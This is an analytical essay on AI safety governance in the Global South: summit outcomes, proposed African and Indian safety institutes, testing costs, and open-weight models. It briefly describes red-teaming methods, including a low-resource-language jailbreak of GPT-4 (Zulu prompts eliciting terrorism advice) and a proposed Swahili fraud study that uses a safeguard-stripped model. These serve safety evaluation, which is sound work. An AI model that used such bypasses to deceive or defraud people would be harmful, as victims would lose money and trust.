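It would work better for systems the government had bought. A ministry that discovered its welfare software was refusing valid claims could switch it off that afternoon, provided it had kept enough staff to process the claims by hand. Barbados could write this into its contracts now, without waiting for the UN. But it lacks bargaining power, since a large company could refuse the clause and lose almost nothing. In a video message to the summit, Macron argued that companies should have to accept the principles of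 his call before they get access to a market. The European Union could plausibly make that threat. Caribbean governments would have a better chance of getting companies to agree if they bought together.

Mottley's demand also reverses a worry that came up in New Delhi, where Arthur Mensch feared that a foreign company or government would switch off AI that a hospital relied on. Her fear was that a small country couldn't switch it off. Both want the customer's own government to control whether the AI keeps running, so a developer would satisfy most of what each asked for if it gave Barbados the power to stop a model and promised not to withdraw the model without notice.

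### One agenda or two lists?

The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. As Xinhua's reports describe it, this safety document mainly urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South.

Mottley said participants had also urged support for an international effort to keep frontier models under human control and proposed regional pools of processors to give every country a basic level of computing power. According to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*, the Finnish government came away with a similar view, that people should develop AI under good governance and share its benefits more evenly. Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, thought the summit had paid attention to the Nordic call on frontier models.

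Mottley said safety and inclusion are inseparable, because a country that can't understand and regulate AI can't protect its own people. This is a stronger reason for putting the two together than the usual one, which is that each side accepts the other's paragraph to get its own. If she is right, paying for inspectors in Bridgetown is safety work, and a developer that refuses to show them its test results is making Barbados less safe.

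But most of the proposals don't depend on one another in that way. A Caribbean pool of processors would help students train models whether or not anyone controlled frontier models, and nobody proposed reserving part of it for safety tests. Human control of frontier models could also improve without any new processors in the South. Brad Smith of Microsoft told the summit that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", and that it needed to spread faster in the South. Both can be true, but ministers still need to know what to do when a useful system arrives before anyone has tested it.

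Two proposals would serve both agendas. Guterres and the Panel want countries to be able to test AI in their own languages and conditions, which could catch a model that gives dangerous help in Bajan creole as well as one that misreads a benefits claim. Shared incident reports would also serve both agendas if governments defined incidents to include slow harms as well as sudden ones. A fund could pay for the testing and the reporting, and Guterres has proposed one for capacity-building.

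The other proposals are parallel but separate, much as the two resolutions were in 2024. Even the programme put access, inclusion and language in a second roundtable.

Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so someone else will have to finish the framework. The Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027, the only further session governments have authorised. His deadline falls six months later.

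## Proposals for producing safety evidence in the Global South

Guterres's framework depends on countries being able to test AI under their own conditions, which most can't yet do. Orembo argues that a country that can't evaluate imported systems has to rely on evidence from elsewhere, which seldom covers its languages or institutions. She reports that Costa Rica's science minister said in Geneva that evidence about AI's risks is concentrated in the same places as AI infrastructure.

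Relying on foreign evidence is sometimes reasonable. Many small countries let the World Health Organization judge whether a medicine is safe and effective, then check for themselves whether their clinics can keep it cold. Similarly, Malawi can reasonably accept a British finding that a model gives no real help with a pathogen, provided the testers also used languages other than English. But a British institute can't find out whether a welfare office in Lilongwe corrects the model's mistakes, so Malawi has to check that itself.

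### New members or new tests

Some proposals would bring more Southern countries into existing tests, while others would change what the tests measure. Suppose Nigeria joins a joint exercise on whether a model helps with cyberattacks. If its engineers run the same English prompts as everyone else, they gain experience and see the results early, but they add nothing to what the group learns about the model. If they write prompts in Hausa about attacks on Nigerian banks, the whole group also learns how the model responds to requests that the English prompts don't cover.

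Adding countries to international AI safety bodies can lead to new tests. Kenya joined the international network of AI safety institutes at its launch in November 2024. The network later ran a testing exercise in ten languages. Kenya was the only African participant, which is probably why Swahili was the only African language included.

Outsiders can find some of these failures too. *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) mentions that GPT-4 gave advice on committing terrorism when prompted in Zulu. Researchers at Brown University in the United States found this weakness using Google Translate. Local testers are harder to replace for studying what happens after the model answers, such as how many fraud victims get their money back.

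Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, would go further. According to Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026), he considers it a bad outcome for Africa if a system creates dependence, or takes African data while the value goes abroad. To test for that, an evaluator would have to read contracts as well as the model's answers.

### Four proposals

Segun and colleagues have the broadest plan. Besides a policy based on human rights, they propose four practical measures:

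- an African AI Safety Institute
- public education about AI
- early warning systems for AI-made disinformation, with benchmarks in at least 25 African languages
- an annual African Union forum on AI safety and security, with an initial mandate of at least ten years

Orembo wants a regional institute that works through the African Union, because Africa's 54 countries can't all staff one of their own. She would give civil society groups a central role, since they often see harms long before officials record them.

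Wiaterek and colleagues instead propose using the Africa AI Council, which Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 African countries, started in 2025. The council would first gather existing experts into a temporary working group, then set up a permanent task force to study local risks and check that deployed models meet its standards. They chose this route partly for speed, because other plans allow 12 to 24 months or more for building national AI governance.

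Research groups in India, Africa and Brazil launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI in New Delhi in February 2026. The title of the launch session used a different name, the Global South AI Safety Research Network. Digital Watch lists five projects for the network's first year: multilingual benchmarks, a classification of gender-related harms, guidelines for government buyers, better methods for studying effects on jobs, and an evaluation of AI tools for health workers.

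| Proposal | Tasks | Money | Access to models | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African AI Safety Institute (Segun and colleagues) | Test African-built models and evaluate frontier ones; study regional risks; develop policy | No cost estimate; a grant supports a smaller research hub | African Union forum would bargain with companies for fair terms | Research hub open in Cape Town; no sign of a continental institute |
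| Institute under the African Union (Orembo) | Test imported systems in African settings; contribute benchmarks | Countries would pool expertise; no figure | Unresolved | Proposed in July 2026 |
| Working group, then task force (Wiaterek and colleagues) | Agree on a regional position; research risks; check deployed models | No figure; existing research groups could be hosts | Risk information through international networks | No sign that the council has set up either |
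| Global South Network for Trustworthy AI (Digital Watch) | Evaluate systems in use; advise buyers | No budget announced at the launch | Mainly systems already in use | First-year projects due by February 2027 |

The research hub in Cape Town is the clearest result so far. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) describes a multi-year grant to set up the hub after Segun and colleagues published their plan. AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025) names the funders as Canada's International Development Research Centre and the British foreign ministry. The hub is a university research lab, so it can't require a company or a ministry to show it anything. African researchers choose what it studies but depend on rich countries for funding.

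Funding from African governments would create a different problem, because an institute under the African Union would answer, at least indirectly, to the governments whose systems it tested. Uganda's government, for example, might object if the institute published how often police cameras picked out the wrong person. Orembo's proposal includes civil society groups, but this would help only if they could publish without the governments' approval.

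The early warning system has a similar weakness. Segun and colleagues want it to monitor social media, messaging and radio for deepfakes and incendiary stories in languages such as Swahili and Oromo. Suppose it scans a million messages a day, of which 100 incite violence. If it catches 90 of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, officials will receive about 10,000 false alarms a day, and fewer than one flag in 100 will be right. A government could also use the system to find its critics. Scanning only public posts, and sending the alerts to journalists and peace groups as well as officials, would reduce both problems.

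Public education about AI could help produce safety evidence, because people can't report an AI harm if they don't know that AI was involved. In a survey of 3,095 South Africans, the Global Center on AI Governance found that around two thirds had a very limited grasp of what "AI" means. Its free online course has had just over 1,000 registrations, so most of the public education still has to be done.

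Several of these bodies would also compete for the same few specialists. Abungu, for example, signed both Segun and colleagues' plan and the proposal for the Africa AI Council. At the New Delhi launch, Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, an Indian engineering university, warned that several AI safety networks were starting at once and asked them to coordinate.

The network's guidelines for government buyers may matter more than its benchmarks. Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant complained at the launch that "there is no penalty of not being safe". A health ministry could create a penalty by refusing to buy any translation tool that made dangerous errors in more than 1% of a set of Chichewa instructions. IDinsight's warning about Kenya's insurance formula might have had more effect if the contract had set a similar limit on errors.

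### Kenya, India and Latin America

Kenya belongs to the network of institutes but has no institute of its own. Thigo represents the country, and its communications regulator runs a sandbox in which it supervises new AI applications. Capital FM Kenya's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) reports that the government is also working with Australia, Britain and others on a safety declaration, with a particular focus on children. Kenya doesn't seem to have published a budget for any of this, or any tests apart from its part in the joint exercise.

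India had 13 AI safety projects by October 2026, but probably not yet a formally established safety institute. The government announced an AI Safety Institute in January 2025. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes a central hub inside the IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme, with universities and companies carrying out the projects. In March 2026 a government magazine, New India Samachar (2026), described the institute as already at work. But in October the mission's chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, said more projects would follow once the institute was formally established, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). An opinion article that month, Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), warned that if India waits, others will define safety for the developing world.

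India has budgeted very little for these projects. The Press Information Bureau gives the AI mission's five-year budget as ₹10,372 crore, a little over $1 billion. The original plan gave ₹20.46 crore, about 0.2%, to Safe and Trusted AI, the part of the mission that includes these projects. That is a little over $2 million for five years, whereas Britain started the body that became its AI safety institute with £100 million. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) adds that the government cut the mission's 2025–26 budget from ₹2,000 crore to ₹800 crore and planned ₹1,000 crore for the following year. India's AI safety institute doesn't seem to have a published budget of its own.

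Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained in October that India hasn't produced a single AI safety benchmark. Taken literally, this is too harsh, because Animesh Mukherjee of IIT Kharagpur co-wrote the study of harmful prompts in ten languages. Vatsa's claim is more defensible if he means a benchmark that the main developers use.

The mission also has a conflict of interest. Business Standard's *IndiaAI Mission leads $27 million seed round in Soket AI* (2026) reports that Soket, a Bengaluru company, has released EKA-1, a model designed to understand over 100 languages. An Indian safety institute ought to test systems like this. But the mission houses the institute and also led the investment in Soket, so a bad result would embarrass the mission. India could avoid this conflict by giving the institute a separate budget and the right to publish.

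Thigo described Kenya as the only member of the institutes' network from the Global South, which means Latin America has no member. The closest equivalent there may be ITS Rio, a Brazilian research institute that helped found the Global South network and is working on evaluation methods. However, ITS Rio has no official power to demand access to a model.

Smaller countries are trying cheaper arrangements. Omelo's *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre* describes a centre that aims to help businesses adopt AI responsibly, protect consumers and reduce reliance on outside assessments. Standards for local businesses could help identify a lender that uses AI carelessly, but they would do little about a dangerous frontier model.

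### Permission and computing power

Nobody can test a closed model before release unless its maker agrees. In an essay for the Brookings series that Okolo commissioned, Grace Chege quotes Sienka Dounia, an African safety researcher who has met scepticism when asking for access. Chege suggests that African evaluators specialise in work developers can't easily do themselves, such as testing in many languages, and offer it in exchange for access.

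This proposal has become more promising since developers promised in New Delhi to test in more languages, because they will need people who speak them. But evaluators paid by developers may have to keep their results secret. African evaluators would produce evidence for African governments only if their contracts let them publish.

Once a model is on sale, anyone can buy access and test it, though a company may close an account that sends it hundreds of harmful requests. Governments could negotiate an exemption. Digital Watch's *Rwanda and Anthropic sign AI partnership* describes an agreement that gives Rwandan public-sector developers access to Claude, credits and training. Whitehead's *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (2026) reports a framework for cooperation on both research and applications. Either government could ask for the right to use its access for safety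 tests and publish the results.

Computing power is also scarce. Chege cites a survey of African data scientists on Zindi, an online platform, which found that only 1% had graphics processors on site, 4% paid for them in the cloud, and 95% used ordinary laptops or free services with tight limits. She adds that most of those who paid could afford only about $1,000 a month, enough for two hours a day on an old Nvidia A100. That is about $17 an hour, several times what large cloud companies charged for a single A100, so the figure may refer to a machine with more than one.

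The shortage matters less for some tests than for others. The language test described earlier used about 430 requests of each of three types. Covering 25 languages would take 32,250 answers per model, or about 16 million tokens at 500 tokens per answer. At $15 per million tokens, that would cost about $240, or $1,200 if the languages need five times as many tokens. Paying people would cost far more. If two native speakers grade every answer, at 100 answers a day each, the grading alone would take 645 person-days.

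A lack of processors therefore can't explain why so few African languages have safety benchmarks. This shortage is a much bigger obstacle to retraining models, or to running the complex automated evaluations that Segun and colleagues say many safety institutes run. An agent that works for hours on each task may use thousands of times as many tokens as a model needs to give a single answer.

India has less excuse for not giving safety testers computing power, since 1% of the processors it had in February would provide them with 380. According to the Takshashila Institution, over 85% of the IndiaAI Mission's computing subsidy has gone to building Indian generative models.

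### What open-weight models allow

Researchers can test open-weight models without permission, because anyone can download their parameters. A tester in Nairobi can run the same model in 2027 and 2029, while a company may change or withdraw one that it sells online. She can also adapt the model, as the ten-language study did.

A criminal can also adapt an open model by removing its safeguards. Counting refusals is therefore less useful, because it doesn't show what someone could do with the altered version. But a tester can remove the safeguards too and measure how much help the criminal would get, which the maker of a closed model would rarely let an outsider do.

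Memory limits which models a data scientist can test. EKA-1's 26 billion parameters take up about 52 gigabytes at the usual precision, so the model fits on one A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. Compressed to a quarter of that size, it would run on a good laptop. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 500 gigabytes even after the same compression, which would require at least seven of these A100s. Most of the data scientists in the Zindi survey could therefore test small open models but not the most capable ones.

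The results also provide little evidence about closed models, which many people use every day. As Chege points out, developers still decide what to release, so a country that builds its testing around one company's open models can be left with no newer ones to study if the company stops releasing them.

For fraud or medical mistakes, the benefits of open models outweigh the risks. Local researchers can find and correct the models' faults, and a fraudster can usually write the message without a model's help. The balance is different for a model that could help someone make a pathogen, because nobody can recall an open model after its release. Governments with the expertise should test for that ability before release, and Southern researchers could then test the released model for everything that depends on language and place.

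### A test of mobile-money fraud in Swahili

Mobile-money fraud would make a good shared test because it would let frontier testers measure how well a model can deceive people and let people concerned about deployment study what happens to the victims.

The researchers could recruit 880 Kenyan adults who agree to receive practice scams at some point over three months. Each participant would get a separate account holding 1,000 shillings of the project's money and keep whatever is left at the end. Trained staff would try to defraud half of them by text, using methods from real cases. An open-weight model with its safeguards removed would attempt the same with the other half, replying in Swahili or Sheng, a Nairobi slang that mixes Swahili and English. The researchers would also ask the leading commercial models to run the same scam, in Swahili and English, and record which refuse.

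The measure of capability is the share of people who send money. Suppose 22 of 440 people do so with trained staff and 44 of 440 with the model. The model would then be twice as effective as the staff, and it can hold thousands of conversations at once. A study of this size would have about an 80% chance of detecting such a difference.

The researchers then count how many people still haven't got their money back 30 days after reporting the loss. If the mobile-money company refunds 11 of the model's 44 victims, 33 suffer a lasting loss. A developer could use the first set of results to improve its safeguards, and a regulator could use the second to set a deadline for refunds.

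Volunteers who expect a scam will be more careful than usual, so the true rates are probably higher. This affects both groups, so the comparison between staff and model is more reliable than either rate alone. The staff who handle complaints must not know which accounts belong to the study, or they might treat those customers better.

Even a bad result wouldn't make this fraud a catastrophe. If a model reached 10 million Kenyans and a tenth of them lost $50 each, they would lose $50 million in total, less than 1% of the $6.5 billion threshold that Ireri and colleagues' definition implies for Kenya. But someone who tests frontier models in London would learn how well a model deceives people in a language few of her colleagues speak, and the Kenyan regulator would learn how often victims don't get a refund.

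Kenya is already a member of the institutes' network and has a regulator with a sandbox, so it could propose the test to the other members. The refund records might be the hardest part to arrange, because Safaricom, which runs the country's largest mobile-money service, was not open about the health insurance formula.
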